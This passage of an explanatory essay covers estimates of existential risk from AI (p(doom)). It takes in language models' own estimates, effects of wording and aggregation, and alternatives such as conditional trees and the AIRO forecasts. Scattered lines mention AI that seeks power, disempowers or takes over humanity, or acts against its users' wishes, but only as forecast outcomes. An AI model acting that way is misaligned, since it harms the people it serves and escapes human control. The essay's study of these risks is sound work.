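In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the first question in the table, word for word. Their median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of the models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the middle 90% of the researchers' answers.

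The models' answers agree closely, but Kauk thinks they are probably not independent judgements. The models learned from what people have written, including published surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. If the models are repeating the same sources, their agreement is weak evidence that the estimate is accurate.

Oddly, the models' median was double the researchers', even though the question was worded identically. The rest of the prompt may partly explain the gap. Kauk's prompt also asked each model to choose the most likely cause from a list of four, with examples such as bioterrorism and AIs that seek power. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave higher answers when the question named a cause, and the list may have raised the models' answers in the same way. Kauk used only one English prompt and suggests varying the wording to test how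 stable the models' answers are.

Kauk varied how long the models reasoned, which barely changed their best guesses. However, the top of their 90% range was 2.7 points higher at maximum reasoning than at medium. More expensive models also gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Nearly half of the variation among single answers came from rerunning the same model at the same setting, so Kauk averaged five runs.

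### Percentages and "1 in X"

The biggest known effect of wording comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute asked college graduates in different ways to estimate the existential risk from AI. In one version, people first saw the odds of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than when the institute asked in the usual way.

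If an answer of 5% fell by six orders of magnitude, it would become 1 in 20 million. Charles Jones's budget model would recommend heavy spending at 5% and none at 1 in 20 million. Wording had a much smaller effect on the AI researchers, whose medians ranged from 5% to 10%. But all their questions asked for an ordinary probability, so their answers could agree and still share a distortion caused by that format.

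The new format replaced percentages with odds and added examples. Very small risks are awkward to express as percentages, because most people think in whole numbers and the smallest above zero is 1%. The "1 in X" format avoids this problem. The lightning example also reminds people how rare some deadly events are, and may shift their answers towards its odds. Separating the two effects would take four groups, one for each combination of percentages or odds, with or without the examples.

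Grace doubts that the result undermines her survey. She argues that someone who believes the risk is one in a million, but feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also said 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if those answers were sincere while all the 5% answers stood for tiny probabilities. This is a good reply to the idea that people round up a tiny probability they already have in mind. It works less well if they have no number in mind until someone asks, because the scale may then help determine their answer.

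She also argues that people who have thought a lot about AI risk must have come across other rare dangers, yet their estimates are similar to or slightly higher than everyone else's. But people who find the risk negligible seldom study it for years, so this group's estimates would probably be high anyway. Finally, she says that the effect has appeared only once, as far as she knows, and that even if it is real, nobody knows which format gives more accurate estimates.

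Questions with known answers could help show which format gives more accurate estimates. Researchers could ask one group for the chance of dying by lightning as a percentage and another for the chance as "1 in X". If the first group typically says 1%, it is overestimating a 1 in 300,000 risk by a factor of 3,000, and its 5% estimate for AI deserves less trust. Grace and colleagues accept that the format might affect AI researchers too, though they expect the researchers' training with numbers to reduce the effect somewhat.

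### The same question, and still no agreement

Careful wording removes only some of the disagreement. In the tournament, everyone estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 0.38% for the 88 superforecasters, 3% for the AI experts, 2% for experts on nuclear and biological risks, and 4.75% for 15 people who study existential risk in general.

The medians are also uncertain because the groups are small. The 95% confidence interval is 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts and 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters. The intervals are wide and overlap slightly, so the roughly eightfold gap between the medians could be much smaller or several times larger.

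Neither the tournament's months of debate nor the project that searched for mind-changing questions removed much of the disagreement.

### Combining the answers

A survey's headline figure also depends on how its organisers combine the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that Grace's dates for future AI depend on two judgements by the analyst. Each respondent gives only three pairs of a year and a probability, so the analyst has to choose how to fit a curve to them, and then how to merge thousands of curves into one.

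Probabilities of extinction skip the first step, but the second can change the result completely. Suppose three forecasters say 0.01%, 5% and 99%. Their mean is 34.7% and their median is 5%. A third method averages the log odds. The result is the same if you multiply the three odds together and take the cube root, which gives their geometric mean:

(0.0001 × 0.0526 × 99)^(1/3) ≈ 0.080

Odds of 0.080 to 1 are a probability of 7.4%. The table shows what happens to each result when one forecaster gives a different answer.

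| The three answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, 5%, 99% | 34.7% | 5% | 7.4% |
| 0.0001%, 5%, 99% | 34.7% | 5% | 1.7% |
| 0.01%, 5%, 60% | 21.7% | 5% | 2.0% |
| 0.01%, 20%, 99% | 39.7% | 20% | 11.9% |

If the sceptic's answer changes from one in ten thousand to one in a million, the mean barely changes, but the geometric mean of the odds falls by more than three quarters. The median depends only on the middle person's answer.

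The mean suits calculations of expected deaths if you think one of the three forecasters is right but have no idea which. The median limits the effect of careless answers and jokes. The geometric mean of the odds treats new evidence consistently. Suppose the forecasters learn something that should double everyone's odds. The geometric mean gives 13.9% whether you combine the old answers and then double the odds, or double each forecaster's odds and then combine them. The mean gives 51.5% in the first case and 36.3% in the second.

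The 2023 survey has the same problem on a larger scale. Its first extinction question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, because a minority of very high answers pulled up the mean. The geometric mean of the odds is undefined, since the answers ran from 0% to 100% and the odds therefore ran from zero to infinity. An analyst could replace every 0% with a small number, but the result would depend on the number chosen. If one answer in twenty were 0%, replacing it with 0.1% instead of 0.0001% would raise the geometric mean by about 40%.

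### Comparisons that survive the wording

Some comparisons between forecasts hold even when the wording of the question changes the estimates. In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked about dates in two formats. Half the respondents gave the probability that machines would outperform people at every task within a set number of years, such as 10, 20 or 50. The others gave the number of years until that probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The 50% point was 34 years away in the first format and 17 in the second. Both were shorter than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast, so respondents in 2023 expected such machines sooner, whichever format they answered.

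Another pair of questions produced an even wider gap. Respondents to the same survey gave a 50% chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that machines could fully automate every occupation by 2116. The two should arrive at about the same time, since a job is made up of tasks. Since 2022, the first date had moved 13 years earlier and the second 48 years earlier.

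The comparison doesn't always hold, since the two extinction averages moved in opposite directions. They moved by only a few points, though, while the dates shifted a lot. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but a different team got 2% when it surveyed similar researchers in 2019. A change from 5% to 2% between surveys may therefore mean very little.

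The question format probably affects how people rank relative to each other less than it affects their figures. If both had to answer in the form "1 in X", someone who says 80% would presumably still give higher odds than someone who says 1%, even if both gave much lower probabilities than before. Researchers could check this by asking the same people in both formats some weeks apart.

Unstable answers aren't evidence that the danger is small. The college graduates' answers show only that people handle tiny probabilities poorly. Grace claims only that her survey disproves what people used to say, that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. This holds whether the true median is 3% or 10%.

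Consistent wording doesn't make a forecast accurate. The AI researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to write a best-selling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, which put the mathematics in the 2040s at the earliest. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* cites a collection of manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 on its AI's progress in mathematics. Within about a month of that release, OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of results. The researchers' forecast for mathematics was at least 17 years too late.

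## Proposed replacements for the single number

Better wording can make answers to the extinction question easier to compare, but some people who dislike p(doom) would rather ask a different question. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a substitute in the same thread as his five objections.

### The minimum policy

Yudkowsky proposed asking, "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" He thought the answers would show much more than p(doom) about how people think things work. In *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, Raemon says "nothing" would be an acceptable answer.

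One commenter there, who answered in full, expects AGI to lead quickly to a superintelligence that nobody can control. If AGI needs models far larger than today's, the commenter's minimum is a permanent worldwide halt, enforced by a military treaty between the United States and China. If a training run costing under $50 million would be enough, the commenter fears that no policy will work. If the commenter had given only a p(doom) of 90%, readers would have learned only that this person was very worried. The longer answer also shows that the commenter's view depends heavily on the cost of building AGI.

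Talking about policies can also uncover agreement. Another reader described a fruitless argument about the value of free speech that ended quickly once the two people discussed what rules they wanted on social media.

The user 1a3orn objected that the question doesn't specify whose policy it means. It could be a UN treaty, a rule made by American regulators, or a plan somehow placed in the heads of the top 20 people at the top 20 labs. 1a3orn also asked why there should be only one, since several measures might work together when none would be enough alone, and asking for one could push people towards dramatic schemes. Someone replied that several policies together still count as a policy, which answers the objection to asking for only one but doesn't settle who would act.

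The phrase "necessary and sufficient" also causes a logical problem. If a treaty and strict control of computer chips would each prevent extinction on its own, neither is necessary. One reader suggested asking for "a minimal sufficient policy" instead.

It is also unclear how much remaining risk is acceptable. A commenter asked whether Yudkowsky meant a policy that leaves a 50%, 10%, 1% or 0% chance of extinction. Raemon guessed that the risk should be no higher than the background risk of nuclear war. Another commenter remembered Yudkowsky saying he'd take any solution with a 50% chance of doom or less, but couldn't find the source. The threshold can change the answer. A, from the earlier example, puts doom at 10% if governments and companies coordinate and 50% if they don't. Her minimum policy is to do nothing if 50% is acceptable, but even coordination isn't enough if the limit is 1%.

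One reader found this pedantic, because someone who asks how to fix a door doesn't want to hear the probability that a new hinge will work. The critic replied that doors are much easier to deal with than the future, and imagined someone in 1920 asking for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France for fifty years. The critic would instead have asked which policies best support peace, and how.

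Raemon likes Yudkowsky's question but finds it noticeably harder to answer than p(doom), because people probably already have an implicit belief about the risk. Another commenter pointed out that the question also has to work in tweets and in shouted conversations at parties. Someone proposed shortening it to "What's your min(pol)?"

### Two numbers

Raemon wants people to at least give separate estimates of the risk if someone builds superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques, and of the overall risk. The first depends on how hard superintelligence is to handle, and the second also depends on how competently people will act.

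A and B, who both put p(doom) at 30%, would now give different answers. If "present conditions" means no coordination, A would say "50% and 30%" and B would say "90% and 30%". Listeners would learn that B thinks the technology is far more dangerous, but not why each person's overall figure is lower than the first. A's is lower because she hopes for coordination, and B's because he doubts that anyone will build superintelligence.

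As with Christiano's "coin flip", people may quote the first figure as if it were the second. The commenter who warned of this in Raemon's thread added that the two figures differ greatly for some people and are nearly the same for others. Readers therefore can't correct a misquoted figure by subtracting a standard amount. The commenter didn't object to asking about situations riskier or safer than the real one, only to making this question the focus.

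### Ranges

Giving a range instead of a single number takes almost no extra effort. *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart of public figures' estimates, shows a range wherever the person gave one. It also marks those who build or fund the systems, and groups people by whether they think outside controls on AI are enough, from "tractable" to "near-certain". This grouping adds a reason for the estimate, which a range alone does not give.

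Ranges can mean different things. Katja Grace's 10–90% reflects confusion about a single question, whereas Scott Aaronson's 5–50% depends on what counts as doom, so he could be quite sure of both ends. A range also leaves open which figure inside it to use. One reader of Liam Robins's post gave 0.2% to 20%, which has an arithmetic midpoint of 10.1% and a geometric midpoint of 2%.

Instead of asking for a probability, one commenter in Raemon's thread would ask whether people expect everyone to be dead within a few decades because of AI. People could then naturally answer "I don't know, it depends on whether there's a treaty", but they could just as naturally answer "probably not", which could mean a 5% chance or a 40% chance.

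### Separate questions for death and disempowerment

Someone who puts extinction at 20% and takeover at 50% might report a p(doom) of 45%, and a listener may take that as the chance that everyone dies. Asking about each outcome separately avoids this confusion.

An EA Forum user ran a set of quick polls that asked separately what counts as doom and how likely it is. The first asked for the mildest outcome that people would still call doom. The options ran from a future of mass suffering, through AI keeping about a thousand people alive in a space station forever, to a world where everyone is much better off but inequality has grown. The later polls, which assumed that someone builds AGI, asked for the chance of mass loss of life, the chance of disempowerment without it, an overall p(doom), and the lowest p(doom) at which building AGI would be unacceptable.

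Twenty-one people answered the first poll, and about 80% of them didn't count disempowerment as doom. The median was 15% for mass loss of life and 15% for disempowerment. The median p(doom) was therefore 15%, but someone who counts both outcomes could add them and get about 30%. The median answer to the last question was 1%, so by a typical respondent's own figures, nobody should build AGI. Only five to seven people answered each of the last three polls, though, and the polls, like Christiano's breakdown, didn't separate extinction from other mass death.

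One reader counted 25 question marks in the poll, which had been described as quick, and said that a proper response would take many hours. He also doubted that some of the scenarios deserved any attention, such as one in which AI freezes people while it overheats the Earth and thaws them afterwards. The pollster defended the long list by saying that people define doom very differently, and the answers supported this.

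### Bensinger's chart

Rob Bensinger thought that arguments on Twitter had become too much about which tribe people belonged to, so in *AI Views Snapshots* (2023) he offered a chart that people could fill in with their own probabilities for about a dozen statements. Several concern "STEM+ AI", meaning AI that does scientific research better than the best human scientists. People estimated how likely it was that STEM+ AI will exist by 2035, that AIs will disempower humanity within ten years of its arrival, that never building it would be a great tragedy, and that governments will generally be reasonable about AI risk. They could also mark the range of probabilities they thought a reasonable and informed person might hold.

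The chart helped people find disagreements. When Audrey Tang, then a minister in Taiwan's government, filled it in, another participant noticed that Tang was very confident that researchers would solve enough of the alignment problem in time and that governments would be reasonable. This looked like their biggest disagreement, and they discussed it right away. Tang had seen policymakers begin to take the risks seriously and expected them to act fast once a harm affected all of society.

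Tang had also given 99% to STEM+ AI existing by 2035 and 1% to it existing by 2100, which looked like a contradiction. Tang explained that human scientists would improve so much that AI would no longer be better than the best of them. Readers could not have learned of this unusual belief from a p(doom) alone.

A longer list gives people more wording to misunderstand. One statement is that if AI wipes out humanity and colonises the universe, the future will go about as well as if humanity had survived, or better. A reader imagined that an AI-only future has a 1% chance of being great and a human future a 40% chance, with both otherwise mediocre. He couldn't tell whether to answer 1%, the chance that the AI-only future is great, or 60%, the chance that the human future would have been mediocre anyway.

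Raemon thinks the chart is too complex to use regularly for measuring opinion, but suits a single survey in which people are willing to put in some effort. Other users built a web version and a spreadsheet to make the charts easier to fill in and compare.

### Smaller losses that people can count

Nobody will be able to check most of these answers for decades, if ever. Forecasters can also predict smaller disasters, which Harford sees as an advantage. People can observe lesser losses of money or life, and these might tell us something about larger risks. He was describing the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which he called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it on 11 September 2026.

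The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) publishes forecasts that language models make every week. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources, and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The institute reports the median forecast of the four eligible models with the highest scores on an index of AI capabilities, taking no more than one from each family (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). At launch, the four were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro.

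The table shows the forecasts from 10 September for a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The human experts answered similar questions in May and June.

| Deadline | Caused by AI: AIRO | Caused by AI: experts | Any cause: AIRO | Any cause: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | – | 0.04% | – |
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | – |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
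| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

The four models' probabilities of an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Harford's figure for that date, under 5%, is lower than the launch figure and may come from a later weekly run.

These headline forecasts are nearly as hard to check as a p(doom). The forecasts that can be checked concern epidemics, cyberattacks and AI systems that act against their users' wishes. A disaster can reach AIRO's thresholds through deaths or through equivalent illness or economic damage. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion, which values a death at $2.2 million, while American agencies use roughly $10 million. A cyberattack that killed nobody could therefore count as a very large disaster, and it might be weak evidence about whether AI could wipe people out.

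The Forecasting Research Institute has also asked people about smaller harms. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports their estimates of the chance that an AI-driven event will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Both the experts and the superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happened, was as likely as not to happen by 2035, which implies about a 31% chance by then on the experts' estimates.

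People can check that forecast within nine years. But the experts and superforecasters gave such similar answers that the event wouldn't show which group understands the danger better. A checkable question can also miss what people care about. The same survey asked when the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released them.

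AIRO's forecasters have a good general record, and in July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. Forecasts about AI have been much less accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months more than AI experts had. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that top human and AI forecasters underestimate AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year. AI had solved one by the end of November.

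Expected risk depends on the speed of progress. In the institute's survey, the median expert gave an AI catastrophe by 2050 a 1% chance if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. AIRO also asks its models how their forecasts would change if AI capabilities six months from now were unusually high relative to their predictions. On that assumption, their estimate for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

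That factor may be unreliable. Alexander reports that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Even a perfect conditional forecast might not show cause and effect. High capability scores next year could coincide with a race between careless companies, which would be dangerous in its own right, so slowing capabilities alone might lower the risk by less than the factor suggests. The institute is testing how well AI models distinguish correlation from causation using a strategy game, in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on.

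### Conditional trees

One commenter in Raemon's thread suggested asking, "Don't tell me what it is. What would change your p(doom)?" The Forecasting Research Institute had already developed a method for this. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each person for the probability that AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100, then for events, each at least 10% likely, that would change that figure a lot. A tree branches at each event, with one probability of extinction if it happens and another if it doesn't.

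The researchers turned the interviews into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how far each answer would move them. A shocking event isn't necessarily a useful one to ask about, because it may be too unlikely. Suppose a forecaster puts extinction at 10% and considers two possible events:

- **A rare shock.** It has a 1% chance of happening and would raise her estimate to 60%. If it doesn't happen, she falls to 9.5%. Her expected change is about 1 percentage point.
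- **A common warning.** It has a 40% chance and would raise her estimate to 16%. If it doesn't happen, she falls to 6%. Her expected change is 4.8 points.

She should therefore watch for the warning. McCaslin and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this measure, given as a percentage of the most a forecaster could learn from any question. The best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and governments failing to respond effectively, scored 6.34%. Another, which scored 3.55%, asks whether AI systems will strip many people of basic rights by 2030, for instance by keeping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens out of a national election. The best of ten popular questions from forecasting websites scored 0.28%. Among questions due to be settled in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the websites.

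The method takes a lot of work, and the study had only eight forecasters. They were sceptical about AI risk, while the experts were all highly concerned, so the comparison can't show whether the two groups' preferences differ because of their views or their training. The scores also depend on people's predictions of how they will change their minds, which may be wrong. The researchers hope to check these predictions when the first questions come due in 2030.

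| Proposal | Effort to answer | Ease of quotation | Can anyone check the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum policy | High | Fair, if the answer names who must act | Only if people adopt the policy, and then barely |
| Two numbers | Low | Easy, but easy to misquote | No better than p(doom) |
| Range | Low | Easy | Even less than a single number |
| Separate questions | Moderate | Easy, one outcome at a time | No better than p(doom) |
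| Bensinger's chart | High | Hard | A few statements, such as STEM+ AI by 2035 |
| AIRO | None for readers, since models do the work | Easy | Yes for smaller losses |
| Conditional trees | Very high | Hard | Yes for the warning events, some by 2030 |

McCaslin and colleagues suggest reducing the cost with shorter interviews, or with language models that write and sort the questions. Models could probably write the questions already. But working out how much each event should change a forecaster's estimate is a conditional problem, and the people Alexander spoke to thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at such problems.
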